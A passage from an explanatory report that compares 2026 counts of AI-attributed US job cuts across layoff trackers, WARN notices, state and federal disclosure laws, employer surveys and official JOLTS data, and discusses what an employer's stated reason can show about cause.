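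Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully "as regulations start to take shape", which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. Penalties for misleading investors would mainly discourage false claims about AI, and Li notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission has already begun to act against companies that make them. A duty to consult workers before replacing them with AI, like the one in the Montefiore nurses' contract, would mainly discourage employers from disclosing cuts that AI did cause. Either kind of rule could lower the number of cuts attributed to AI, even if AI replaced more people than ever.

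## How do other layoff trackers and legal notices compare?

Some other counts of AI-related job cuts in 2026 are higher than Challenger's and some are lower, mostly because they cover different employers and define an AI layoff differently. In March 2025, New York began asking employers to state in their legal notices of large layoffs whether technology contributed to the cuts, and in the first year none named AI.

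### Trackers of technology layoffs

Layoffs.fyi is a public database that Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, has kept since March 2020. It covers technology companies worldwide and lists more than 4,400 rounds of layoffs. Lee includes a round if the company announced it, the press reported it or he could verify it another way. He leaves out rumors, so the totals are probably too low.

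Lee also keeps a separate list of AI layoffs. *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes any that "the company or press attributed to AI", whether the company wanted to pay for AI, replace people with it or respond to its effects on the market. Challenger's AI category covers roughly the same range of reasons. The main difference is that Lee accepts a journalist's judgment of the reason, while Challenger relies mostly on the employer.

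Layoffs.fyi, which counts layoffs of every kind, had recorded 123,305 people laid off at 289 companies by September 2, 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was 122,549, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*.

Lee's worldwide count is smaller than Challenger's, even though Challenger covers only employers based in the United States. Challenger recorded 154,445 technology cuts in 2025 and about 149,000 in the first seven months of 2026. The most likely explanation is that Challenger counts planned cuts, including vacant posts and reductions spread over several years, while Lee counts employees laid off. They may also classify different companies as technology companies.

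Timing also affects the comparison. TrueUp, another technology tracker, estimates monthly totals from reports of layoffs. Its count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by May 22, according to TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026), and April was the only month so far with 20,000 or fewer. Challenger recorded 33,361 technology cuts that April. If a company announces layoffs in April and carries them out in May, the two series could count them in different months.

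Trackers that name companies also suggest which employers contributed to Challenger's record AI total in May. TechSpot reported 8,000 layoffs at Meta to offset its AI spending and about 4,000 at Cisco, a networking equipment maker that was investing in AI infrastructure. The payments company PayPal reportedly planned to cut about 4,760 jobs over two to three years, which would equal 83 percent of the financial technology cuts Challenger recorded that month. If Challenger attributed all three companies' cuts to AI, they would make up 43 percent of May's AI total.

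The software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs as it adopted AI, but it said the layoffs were "not about AI". Challenger may therefore have listed another reason for them.

### Databases of WARN notices

No federal agency gathers WARN notices in one place, so private databases such as LayoffTracker and WARN Firehose collect them from the states. WARN Firehose's *Methodology* lists fields for the employer, the place, the number of workers, the dates of the notice and the layoff, and the type of layoff, but none for the reason. These databases therefore can't be used to count AI layoffs, however complete they are.

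Legal notices are useful for checking whether and where a layoff is due to happen. LayoffTracker lists a layoff under the place where the employees work, and under the date of the layoff if the notice gives one. Challenger often lists it under the employer's headquarters, and counts it in the month it was announced.

Amazon eliminated 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, including more than 2,300 in Washington State, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee's *Congressional Report into AI’s Impact on American Jobs* (2025). Challenger counted 40,108 job cuts in the state that month. Even if Challenger assigned all 14,000 to Washington, where Amazon is based, about 26,000 cuts remain unexplained. Challenger may have recorded far more cuts for Amazon than the company confirmed, or other employers may account for more of October's AI total than the state figures suggest.

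WARN databases also miss many layoffs. Federal law generally covers only layoffs of 50 or more workers at one site, some employers break the law by not filing, and Arkansas, New Hampshire and Wyoming don't publish their notices, so LayoffTracker treats its totals as a minimum. A plan like Procter & Gamble's won't appear until the company schedules a large enough layoff at one U.S. site, and may never appear if it shrinks by leaving jobs unfilled.

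The newest WARN figures are the least reliable, because some states publish only once a quarter. The four largest layoffs in WARN Firehose's *US Layoffs* (2026), an early summary of the notices for November 2026, were all in New Jersey, and the fourth involved only 58 workers. The summary evidently left out most of the country, so the "easing in workforce disruptions across the nation" it described is no evidence against the 71 percent rise in Challenger's count that month.

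### Compiled lists of AI layoffs

Programs.com, a website that promotes degree programs in AI and cybersecurity, keeps a *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025). As of October 2, it put the 2026 total at 172,871 people at 37 companies. Challenger had counted about 120,100 by the end of September.

Part of the gap exists because Duarte's list includes foreign companies, such as the bank HSBC and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Multi-year targets don't explain the gap, because Duarte counts them in the year a company announces them, much as Challenger does.

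The rest comes from a looser definition. The list is supposed to include only layoffs that a company or major news outlet directly attributed, at least in part, to AI or automation. But the evidence for ASML's 1,700 cuts is that the company had record orders because of the AI boom and that its finance chief spoke of making changes "at a moment of strength". Neither fact suggests that AI caused the cuts. The list also includes the 16,000 jobs Amazon cut in January 2026, which equal 30 percent of the gap and which Challenger almost certainly filed under another reason.

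The list also includes UPS. If Duarte counted the 30,000 cuts UPS announced in January, which Challenger seems to have classified as "Contract Loss", UPS and Amazon together would come close to the whole difference of about 52,700. Other differences could then largely cancel out, because Challenger counts some employers that the list omits.

The Programs.com total for the first nine months of 2026 was 15 percent higher than its total for all of 2025, while Challenger's had more than doubled. Employers becoming more explicit about AI could explain the difference, because a loose list would have included the vaguer cases all along, while Challenger would have started counting them only when employers named AI. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the Programs.com list depends on a few very large companies and on how thoroughly its compiler searches.

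In July, Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) gave a narrower total of 90,065 AI-linked cuts at technology companies worldwide. It assigned 51,076 of these to the United States, so counting only U.S. cuts lowers the total by 43 percent. The split by country is uncertain, because the article listed 1,600 cuts at Atlassian under Australia, the company's home country, while Duarte gives the same number for Atlassian's cuts worldwide.

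The loosest definition comes from the Office of Rep. Foushee, which cited Challenger's count of 54,694 AI cuts in 2025 and then listed companies with layoffs "linked to AI restructuring". The five largest entries, for UPS, Microsoft, Amazon, Verizon and Accenture, add up to about 101,000. The list also includes roughly 600 people from Meta's AI unit and more than 200 AI workers at Google, though having worked on AI doesn't mean that AI replaced them.

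Such lists draw on one another, so agreement among them would not be strong confirmation. For example, in March 2026 the research firm RationalFX used WARN notices, TrueUp, TechCrunch and Layoffs.fyi to estimate that AI was behind 20 percent of the year's technology layoffs, according to BusinessGhana's *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs* (2026).

The next table sets the latest figures beside Challenger's closest equivalent.

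| Source | What it counts | Latest figure | Challenger's closest figure | Main reasons for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layoffs.fyi | Technology layoffs worldwide, for any reason | 123,305 by September 2, 2026 | About 149,000 technology cuts by the end of July | Challenger includes vacant posts and long-term plans |
| Compare the Cloud | AI-linked technology layoffs worldwide | 90,065 in July 2026 | 112,713 AI cuts by the end of July | Challenger covers all industries, but only US-based employers |
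| Duarte | AI-related layoffs worldwide, all industries | 172,871 by October 2, 2026 | About 120,100 AI cuts by the end of September | Foreign companies and a looser definition |
| WARN databases | Large layoffs at US sites | No AI count | 142,393 AI cuts by the end of November | The databases don't record a reason |
| New York's WARN form | Large layoffs in New York that the employer links to technology | None naming AI in the first year | No state count by reason | Different question, smaller area, legal setting |

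### New York's question about technology

New York was the first state to ask employers whether AI had contributed to a mass layoff. It added a checkbox to the form that employers must file at least 90 days before a large layoff or closing. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the change in her State of the State address in January 2025, and it took effect that March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

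The form asks about "technological innovation or automation", which covers more than AI. An employer that ticks the box must then say which technology it used, with AI and robots among the options. It is less clear how strong the connection to the layoffs must be, because sources word the question differently. National Law Review uses "contributed to", *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) uses "related to", and TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* uses "due to". An employer for whom AI was one of several minor reasons might answer yes to the first version and no to the last.

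No business reported AI as a reason in the first year, according to National Law Review. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) repeated the finding in December 2026 but described it as covering the year since the change, so it may not include notices from after the spring. Some employers could also have ticked the box and named another technology, such as warehouse robots.

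National Law Review offers two explanations: AI wasn't contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or employers weren't reporting it. The first is more plausible than it may seem. From July 2025 to February 2026, employers attributed about 11 percent of the cuts in Challenger's national count to AI, but most of those cuts probably came from a few companies, and many of them may not have had a large layoff in New York.

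Amazon's October 2025 layoffs included nearly 700 jobs in New York City, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee. A cut of that size would normally require a layoff notice. Duarte reports that Beth Galetti, a senior vice president at Amazon, had cited advances in AI as one reason the company could operate with fewer people. If Amazon filed a notice for the New York jobs, it did not mention AI in it.

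### Why a form and a press statement can differ

An employer could honestly cite AI in public and leave it off a WARN notice. A chief executive who talks about AI is usually describing the whole company, while a WARN notice covers particular jobs at particular sites. If AI replaces customer service staff in Texas and a merger eliminates accounting jobs in New York, the company can cite AI in its press release and correctly leave it off the New York notice.

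The form also seems to cover technology that the employer already uses. Salesforce, which said AI agents had taken over customer service work, would clearly need to tick the box if the jobs were in New York. A company that expects AI to do the work later, or that cuts staff to pay for data centers, could reasonably leave the box empty. Challenger would count all three cases under AI.

But employers also have reasons not to check the box. The form creates a record that unions and dismissed workers could use, and unlike a press statement, it gives a company no room to present AI as part of a promising strategy. Sarah Rodehorst, who heads a human resources software company, told Bloomberg that attributing a layoff to AI carried "real reputational risk," according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Hochul's original proposal would have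 given employers another reason, because it would have required them to give workers access to training and support if they laid them off because of AI, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*.

Vague rules make it easier for employers to leave the checkbox empty. Gutstein and Uddin call it mandatory, but the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that the state still needed to make clear what counts and whether an answer is required. Until then, he said, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". An empty box could mean that the employer decided the answer was no or never considered the question. Requiring a yes or no with a sentence of explanation would at least separate those cases.

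The zero is therefore weak evidence about how many jobs AI has eliminated in New York. It is better evidence that employers don't repeat their public explanations on legal forms. The form alone doesn't show whether they exaggerate AI's role in public or leave it out of their filings.

### New state laws

Two other states have since passed their own rules. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 took effect in October 2026. According to Giella, it requires employers to state in their WARN notices whether a reduction is connected to AI or other technological change.

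California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a similar law, SB 951, on September 30, 2026. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that employers will have to make additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The law does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties. It takes effect in July 2027, and the state's employment department must then publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement. "Causes" could be a stricter test than New York's "contributed to", so the two states' figures may not be comparable.

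In January 2026, New York State Senator Jeremy Cooney introduced *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would write into law the duty to disclose AI or automation in WARN notices. A broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, passed both houses of the legislature in June, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026).

The broader bill would apply to publicly traded corporations and to businesses with more than 50 employees that operate in New York. Each year they would report how many employees AI had displaced, how many work hours it had removed or added, how many jobs it had created, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. The state would publish totals by industry, region and business size, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information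 Act* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still urging Hochul to act on the bill in early September.

The figures on unfilled positions would be especially valuable because WARN notices leave out such positions and Challenger usually learns of them only when a company announces a plan.

### Federal proposals

The main federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced it on November 5, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Three representatives introduced a House version in June 2026. In December, Giella still described the proposal as a bill before Congress.

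The Warner-Hawley bill would require federal agencies, publicly traded companies and some private ones to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter, according to Print and Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*. The department would publish the data. The usefulness of the data would depend on how an AI-related layoff is defined, and short descriptions of the bill can be read in different ways. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) refers to "AI related layoffs", which could include layoffs made to free up money for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025) refers to layoffs tied to "AI automation", which suggests that AI must take over the work.

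Supporters argue that Congress can't respond sensibly to AI's effects on work without measuring them. The reports would cover hiring and retraining as well as layoffs, so they could show jobs that AI creates, which Challenger's table of reasons can't show. Every covered company would also have to report, even if it didn't want publicity.

The objections are mostly practical. Shawn Matthew Clark, a lawyer at Littler, told SHRM that Hochul's proposal was "one more content obligation" for employers and came without guidance on how to present the information or what the state would do with it. A quarterly federal report would raise the same concerns on a larger scale. According to *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?* (Urwin, 2025), the bill also faces a political obstacle because it could conflict with the Trump administration's support for AI.

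New York's experience suggests that employers could also report almost no AI layoffs on a national form if they must decide for themselves whether AI was the cause and gain nothing by saying yes. Clear definitions, audits and penalties would help, but a company often has several reasons for a layoff and may not know which was decisive.

A second bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, relies less on employers' explanations. It would require them to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but would also add questions about AI to federal surveys and have the Labor Department track how workers move between jobs that AI affects. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center supported the bill and asked for standard definitions, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus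 Center, a think tank at George Mason University, proposed adding workers' occupations to the wage records that employers already submit. Researchers could then see which jobs were shrinking at companies that use AI without having to ask anyone for the cause.

The Labor Department does not appear to have begun collecting employers' reports of AI layoffs. Its Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) in August, but these categories describe how much AI might affect a kind of work and don't record why an employer cut a job.

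## Do surveys and official statistics show the same losses?

Few employers say in surveys that they have laid anyone off because of AI, and government data show no general rise in US layoffs in 2026. Both findings are consistent with Challenger's AI count. The record 38,579 AI-attributed cuts announced in May 2026 would have made up about 2 percent of that month's layoffs even if they had all taken effect at once. A survey that counts firms rather than workers also reveals little about layoffs at a few very large companies. The surveys suggest that AI affects hiring more often than it leads to layoffs, and Challenger's count mostly misses slower hiring.

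### Regional surveys of employers

The regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regularly survey businesses in their districts. They publish only combined results, so an employer can't use its answer to impress investors and has less reason to worry about bad press.

The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports on surveys of firms in New York and northern New Jersey from August 2026. Among service firms that used AI, 4 percent had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1 percent a year earlier. About 15 percent had hired fewer people than they would have without AI, while 13 percent had hired more. Just over a third had retrained staff. No manufacturer reported AI layoffs in either year.

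AI use had also spread from 40 percent of service firms to 61 percent, so the share of all service firms with AI layoffs rose from about 0.4 percent to 2.4 percent. That is a sixfold increase, but the published figures are rounded, and the true multiple could be between about 4 and 14. AI layoffs in the region were rare but becoming more common, which is consistent with the rise in Challenger's count.

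These percentages don't show how many people lost their jobs. A firm that replaced one bookkeeper counts as much as a firm that laid off 1,000 people. The New York Fed also didn't say how many firms answered. If 200 of the service firms used AI, for instance, 4 percent would be eight firms.

Far more firms have expected to make AI layoffs than have reported making them. In August 2025, 13 percent expected to do so within six months, according to Fortune (2025). The 4 percent figure from August 2026 covers a later half-year, so it doesn't directly test that forecast. But the forecast could only have been right if AI layoffs were about three times as common in the earlier half-year, even though AI use was growing. More likely, many firms expected layoffs that they didn't make.

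*AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (Campus Technology, 2025) reports that nearly a quarter of the service firms planning to use AI in 2025 expected to hire fewer workers. It also cites a Dallas Fed survey in which 10 percent of executives said AI had reduced their need for workers, far more than the 1 percent of New York firms that reported layoffs that year. The regions and questions differ, but an employer that needs fewer workers can often wait for people to leave instead of laying them off.

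When the St. Louis Fed asked how AI would affect staffing over the next 12 months, 49 percent of respondents expected no noticeable effect, nearly 20 percent expected a slight reduction, and 18 percent expected the skills they needed to change rather than the number of staff, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*. One restaurant operator said automated ordering had eliminated a drive-through position, a cut probably too small for Challenger to hear about.

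### What finance chiefs reported and expected

A national survey of chief financial officers distinguishes AI's effects on employment so far from the effects executives expected next. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, analyzed answers from 734 senior finance executives. Of these, 603 belonged to a regular panel that answered between November 11 and December 16, 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026).

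| Average effect of AI on a company's employment | 500 or more workers | Fewer than 500 workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, as reported | −0.01% | −0.01% |
| 2026, as expected | −0.70% | +0.08% |

The reported effect for 2025 is practically zero, but the survey was too coarse to detect small losses. Executives chose from ranges such as a decrease of 1 to 5 percent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range. They counted "little to no change" as zero, so a company with 50,000 employees could have cut several hundred jobs because of AI without affecting the average.

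The researchers weighted the answers to represent the whole economy and estimated that AI would reduce employment in 2026 by 501,836 jobs, or just under 0.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 262,000 to 741,000. Finance and high-skill services account for about three-quarters of the expected loss. The estimates for manufacturing and construction, and for low-skill services, are too uncertain to rule out zero loss.

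Fortune (2026) described this forecast as a ninefold increase from the 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025, but the two numbers measure different things. The forecast is a net change in employment, so it includes jobs companies leave unfilled and subtracts jobs AI creates. The 55,000 is Challenger's total of announced cuts. Fortune also reported that 44 percent of the finance chiefs planned some AI-related job cuts. In the paper, 44 percent described at least some roles or responsibilities that AI would replace. That doesn't necessarily mean job cuts, because a company can automate part of someone's job and keep the person.

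The forecast for 2026 is about 3.5 times the number of AI-attributed cuts that Challenger counted through November. If the forecast is right, most of the reduction must have happened without an announcement that Challenger classified under AI. But the executives may have been too pessimistic, as the service firms in New York seem to have been.

The survey and Challenger's count also differ because the survey was mainly about the typical company. Executives reported the effects of using AI, and Baslandze and colleagues explained that they were less concerned with the few firms that develop AI or build its infrastructure. Those firms matter a great deal to Challenger's count. If Meta lays people off to pay for data centers, it might not report those layoffs as an effect of using AI.

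Later rounds of the survey gave similar results. In the first quarter of 2026, the Richmond Fed (2026) found little evidence of a substantial AI-driven decline in employment. The next round ran from May 18 to June 5, just as Challenger's AI count peaked, and more firms were laying off workers than before. Of the firms laying off workers or leaving positions open, 57.1 percent cited uncertain demand, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026). The bank gave no figure for AI. Uncertain demand could easily have been the usual reason at ordinary firms while AI led Challenger's table, because the table counts jobs rather than firms and a few large technology companies can dominate it.

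Baslandze and colleagues also noted that a 2025 analysis by Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and a 2026 survey of executives in several countries by Yotzov and colleagues had found modest net effects on employment. Neither study examined differences between large and small firms, which is where the finance chiefs' forecasts diverged most.

### Comparing the AI count with national layoffs

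The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) is the US government's monthly estimate of hires, quits, layoffs and job openings. It samples about 21,000 workplaces across private nonfarm employers and civilian government. The next table compares Challenger's AI count with JOLTS estimates of layoffs and discharges. The February to May figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), and the October figure comes from Advisor Perspectives' *JOLTS and the Business Cycle*.

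| Month in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Layoffs and discharges | AI cuts relative to layoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 4,680 | 1,714,000 | 0.3% |
| March | 15,341 | 1,884,000 | 0.8% |
| April | 21,490 | 1,667,000 | 1.3% |
| May | 38,579 | 1,708,000 | 2.3% |
| October | 1,265 | 1.6 million | 0.1% |

The 2.3 percent share for May is close to an upper limit, because it assumes all 38,579 cuts were layoffs in the United States that took effect that month. The May layoff estimate was also preliminary. A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 1.8 million layoffs for June and described the number as unchanged, which suggests it had revised May upward. If there were 1.8 million layoffs in May, the share would be 2.1 percent.

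The announced AI cuts would be very hard to see in the official layoff total. Estimated layoffs rose by 41,000 from April to May, and the Bureau described the number as unchanged because it can't reliably measure such a small difference from its sample. Even if every AI cut announced in May had been an extra layoff that happened immediately, the cuts would have added fewer than 41,000 layoffs.

The two series did not move together in the spring either. From March to May, the AI count rose by about 23,000 while layoffs fell by 176,000. By October, layoffs were 324,000 lower than a year earlier. In *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, Irwin (2026) described the 1 percent layoff rate as near historic lows.

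The two series would differ even if every employer told the truth and Challenger missed nothing, because they record different events.

| Event | Challenger | JOLTS layoffs and discharges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company announces 1,000 layoffs for next year | Counts them now | Counts them when the workers leave |
| It includes vacant positions in its announced cuts | Counts them | Doesn't count them |
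| It includes early retirements in its announced cuts | Counts them | Puts them under other separations |
| It includes jobs in other countries | May count them | Doesn't count them |
| A shop fires a worker for misconduct | Doesn't count it | Counts it |
| A summer job ends | Doesn't normally count it | Counts it |
| A small firm lays off three people | Rarely hears of it | Includes such layoffs in its estimate |

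JOLTS also doesn't record why employers let people go, so it has no AI figure to compare with Challenger's. Many of the 1.7 million layoffs and discharges it counts each month are ordinary turnover in construction, restaurants and temporary work. AI could therefore noticeably affect office jobs and still account for a tiny share of the total.

The information industry, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and film, is a better place to look for these losses. It had 51,000 layoffs in May 2026, compared with 34,000 in May 2025. From February to May 2026 it averaged about 55,000 a month, 21,000 more than in May 2025. Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI averaged 20,000 a month over those months.

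The close match is partly luck. A single month is a poor baseline, some of the AI cuts came from other industries, and many had probably not taken effect yet. JOLTS also classifies computer makers such as Dell under manufacturing and much computer consulting under professional services. But layoffs in the information sector rose by about as much as the AI count, so the announced technology cuts may well have led to actual layoffs.

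In October 2026, layoffs in the information sector rose by another 25,000 from the month before, although employers across all industries attributed only 1,265 newly announced cuts to AI. Some of the October layoffs could be cuts announced earlier, and others could be unrelated to AI. JOLTS data can't separate the two.

### Occupations exposed to AI

Some economists compare workers whose jobs AI could affect with workers whose jobs it mostly can't, rather than asking employers why they cut jobs. They rate an occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks that a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could affect. If AI is eliminating jobs, workers in highly exposed occupations should be doing worse than others, particularly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

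Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, tested this with unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. For each state and month, they divided the number of people claiming benefits in a group of occupations by the number employed in it. This approximates the chance that someone in that kind of work is claiming unemployment benefits. Exposure ranged from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computer and mathematical jobs. For each quarter they then fitted a line relating exposure to the logarithm of this risk:

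log(risk) = *a* + *b* × exposure

A negative *b*, the usual result, means that exposed workers were less likely to be unemployed. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk was typically 20 to 80 percent lower for a fully exposed group than for an unexposed one. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. In the most exposed occupations, unemployment risk leveled off after the release.

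Frank and colleagues considered whether an earlier AI product could explain the timing. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests computer code, became publicly available in June 2022. But it would hardly have affected office administrators, architects or lawyers, whose risk rose at about the same time.

Interest rates fit the data better than AI does. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. AI exposure seemed to have a large and highly significant effect after the launch when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model. The apparent effect was no longer significant, and added almost nothing to the model's explanatory power, once they allowed higher rates to affect exposed occupations more than others.

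The study is good evidence against attributing everything that happened after November 2022 to ChatGPT. Its evidence that interest rates were the cause is weaker, because it covers only one steep rise in rates. Any other lasting change that began in early 2022, such as a correction after the pandemic hiring boom, would probably fit the data almost as well.

The study also provides little evidence about the cuts attributed to AI in 2026, because its unemployment records end in October 2025. About 84 percent of the AI-attributed cuts that Challenger had recorded by November 2026 came in October 2025 or later.

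Young workers may be a different case. A Stanford study of payroll data found that employment fell among early-career workers in exposed occupations. Unemployment claims can miss this kind of decline. A company that stops hiring junior programmers will soon employ fewer of them, but the graduates it would have hired may not qualify for benefits. The payroll result and Frank's result can therefore both be right about what happened. They conflict only if one treats the decline among young workers as proof that AI caused it.

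Frank and colleagues studied graduates using about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. People who graduated in 2021 or later entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates had, and again the gap opened before ChatGPT's release. The researchers also used university syllabi and found that graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed material found work faster after the launch. One would expect the opposite if AI were destroying demand for those skills. But their analysis of job searches excludes the graduates who did worst, those who found no job within three years.

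(Frank is affiliated with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, and one co-author works at Revelio. Microsoft sells AI products, which is a reason to want independent replication but not to dismiss the result.)

### Job losses that no one announces

An employer can shrink without laying anyone off. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 employees and 1,000 of them leave each year. If AI lets it hire replacements for only half of those who leave, it has 500 fewer jobs after a year. JOLTS records 1,000 departures and 500 hires but no layoffs, and Challenger records nothing unless the company announces a plan to cut jobs.

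A small fall in hiring can exceed all the job cuts attributed to AI in a month. American employers hired about 5.2 million people in May 2026, so a 1 percent fall would mean 52,000 fewer hires in a month, more than the AI-attributed cuts in any month so far. An accounting firm in the St. Louis Fed's survey said it needed to add fewer staff than it had planned because AI had increased the amount of work it could handle by 30 to 40 percent.

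The national hiring figures don't clearly show whether this is common. Employers in finance and insurance, an industry highly exposed to AI, hired 123,000 people in May 2026, 16 percent fewer than a year earlier, and job openings were down by a third. But openings in the industry jumped by 162,000 in October. Irwin reported that openings in professional and business services also rose, by 108,000, and noted that these were among the jobs that seemed most vulnerable to AI.

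One month of job openings data is weak evidence either way. Openings in finance and insurance fell by 171,000 between March and May, so the October increase is within the range of the survey's recent swings. An opening is also not yet a hire, and an employer can advertise for AI specialists while leaving its clerical jobs unfilled.

Slower hiring hits new graduates hardest because they have no job to keep. In an economy that CME Group described as "low hire, low fire", established workers can feel secure while graduates struggle to find work, and the layoff figures stay low. AI is one possible cause, but high interest rates and uncertain demand would also slow hiring. Frank and colleagues also cited an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of how much white-collar work AI could automate. The employers raised their estimates but didn't change their hiring plans.

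Layoff counts can also miss contractors, because JOLTS counts agency workers under the agency that employs them, not the company where they work. If a bank replaces 200 agency staff with software, the bank reports no layoffs. The agency reports 200 only if it lets them all go rather than finding them other work, and it may not know that software was the reason. Challenger would learn of the change only if someone made it public.

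Work that American companies send abroad doesn't appear in JOLTS. If an American retailer uses a chatbot for calls that an overseas contractor used to answer, the contractor's laid-off workers will almost certainly be missing from US statistics, and probably from Challenger's count.

### Could national data miss the early losses?

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* in October 2026 that labor statistics showed no sign of AI taking over jobs on a massive scale.

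Job growth supports her view. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). AI-attributed cuts more than doubled over the same period. Growth might have been faster without AI, but something else must have had a larger effect on total employment. The Associated Press, which wrote the article, blamed the weak hiring of 2025 on high interest rates and uncertainty over trade policy.

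The strongest reply to Magrini is that national data can miss losses that are recent or concentrated in a few places. In October 2026, about 7.1 million Americans were unemployed, or 4.1 percent of the labor force. If all 142,393 AI-attributed cuts from January to November had each left an American unemployed and looking for work, they would have added only 0.08 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which the government publishes to one decimal place. Baslandze and colleagues wrote that even the much larger effects they forecast "may be difficult to detect in aggregate statistics".

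There are also signs that AI's effects are at an early stage. In the New York Fed's survey, only 17 percent of workers at the typical service firm that used AI were using it, and most firms had invested little. Frank and colleagues found a few states where unemployment risk in computer and mathematical jobs rose after ChatGPT's release, and they accepted that timing alone couldn't rule out AI as a cause there. These states included California and Washington, where many large technology companies are based, but also Alaska, which has few technology companies. With 50 states to examine, one or two may show such a rise by chance.

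The reply successfully defends the claim that AI has eliminated tens of thousands of jobs, or even a few hundred thousand, but not the claim Magrini was answering. If AI had replaced several million American workers by the autumn of 2026, layoffs probably wouldn't have fallen over the year, nor would the unemployment rate have been 4.1 percent.

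## What can a stated reason show about cause?

When an employer sincerely blames AI for job cuts, its statement is good evidence of what its managers planned or expected, but much weaker evidence that the jobs would have survived without AI. "Because of AI" can mean at least four things, and the same statement can be true in one sense and false in another.

### Four meanings of "because of AI"

The plainest meaning of attributing a job cut to AI is that an AI system now does the work the employees used to do. Managers usually know whether they have installed a system and what it is for, so a sincere and specific statement of this kind deserves some weight. But they can misjudge how much work remains for other staff, who may be correcting the system's mistakes or handling the cases it can't, so confirming that the system replaced the employees requires records of the work itself.

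An employer may instead mean that it expects AI to make the jobs unnecessary. If the employer is sincere, this claim is true, because it concerns only what managers believe. Such expectations are often wrong. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount over the next year, but only 14 percent of respondents in 2026 reported that it had. Even so, 39 percent of the 2026 respondents expected a reduction over the following year. John Graham, who directs the survey of finance chiefs, told Fortune that the productivity gains executives see from AI are so far more a wish than a fact.

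Companies seem to cut jobs often because of what they expect AI to do. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) reported on a survey of executives about such cuts in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*. According to *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 60 percent of the 1,006 executives surveyed had reduced staff in anticipation of AI, while 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. The contrast is a little unfair, because the 2 percent leaves out smaller cuts.

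A company can also cut jobs to pay for AI. A sincere statement to that effect shows how managers thought about the budget, but money is interchangeable. Suppose a company saves $100 million on payroll, spends $100 million more on AI and buys back $100 million of its own shares. It could truthfully say the layoffs paid for the AI or for the buyback. Budget documents would help show that AI spending led to the cuts if they showed that managers had planned to keep the jobs until the AI budget grew.

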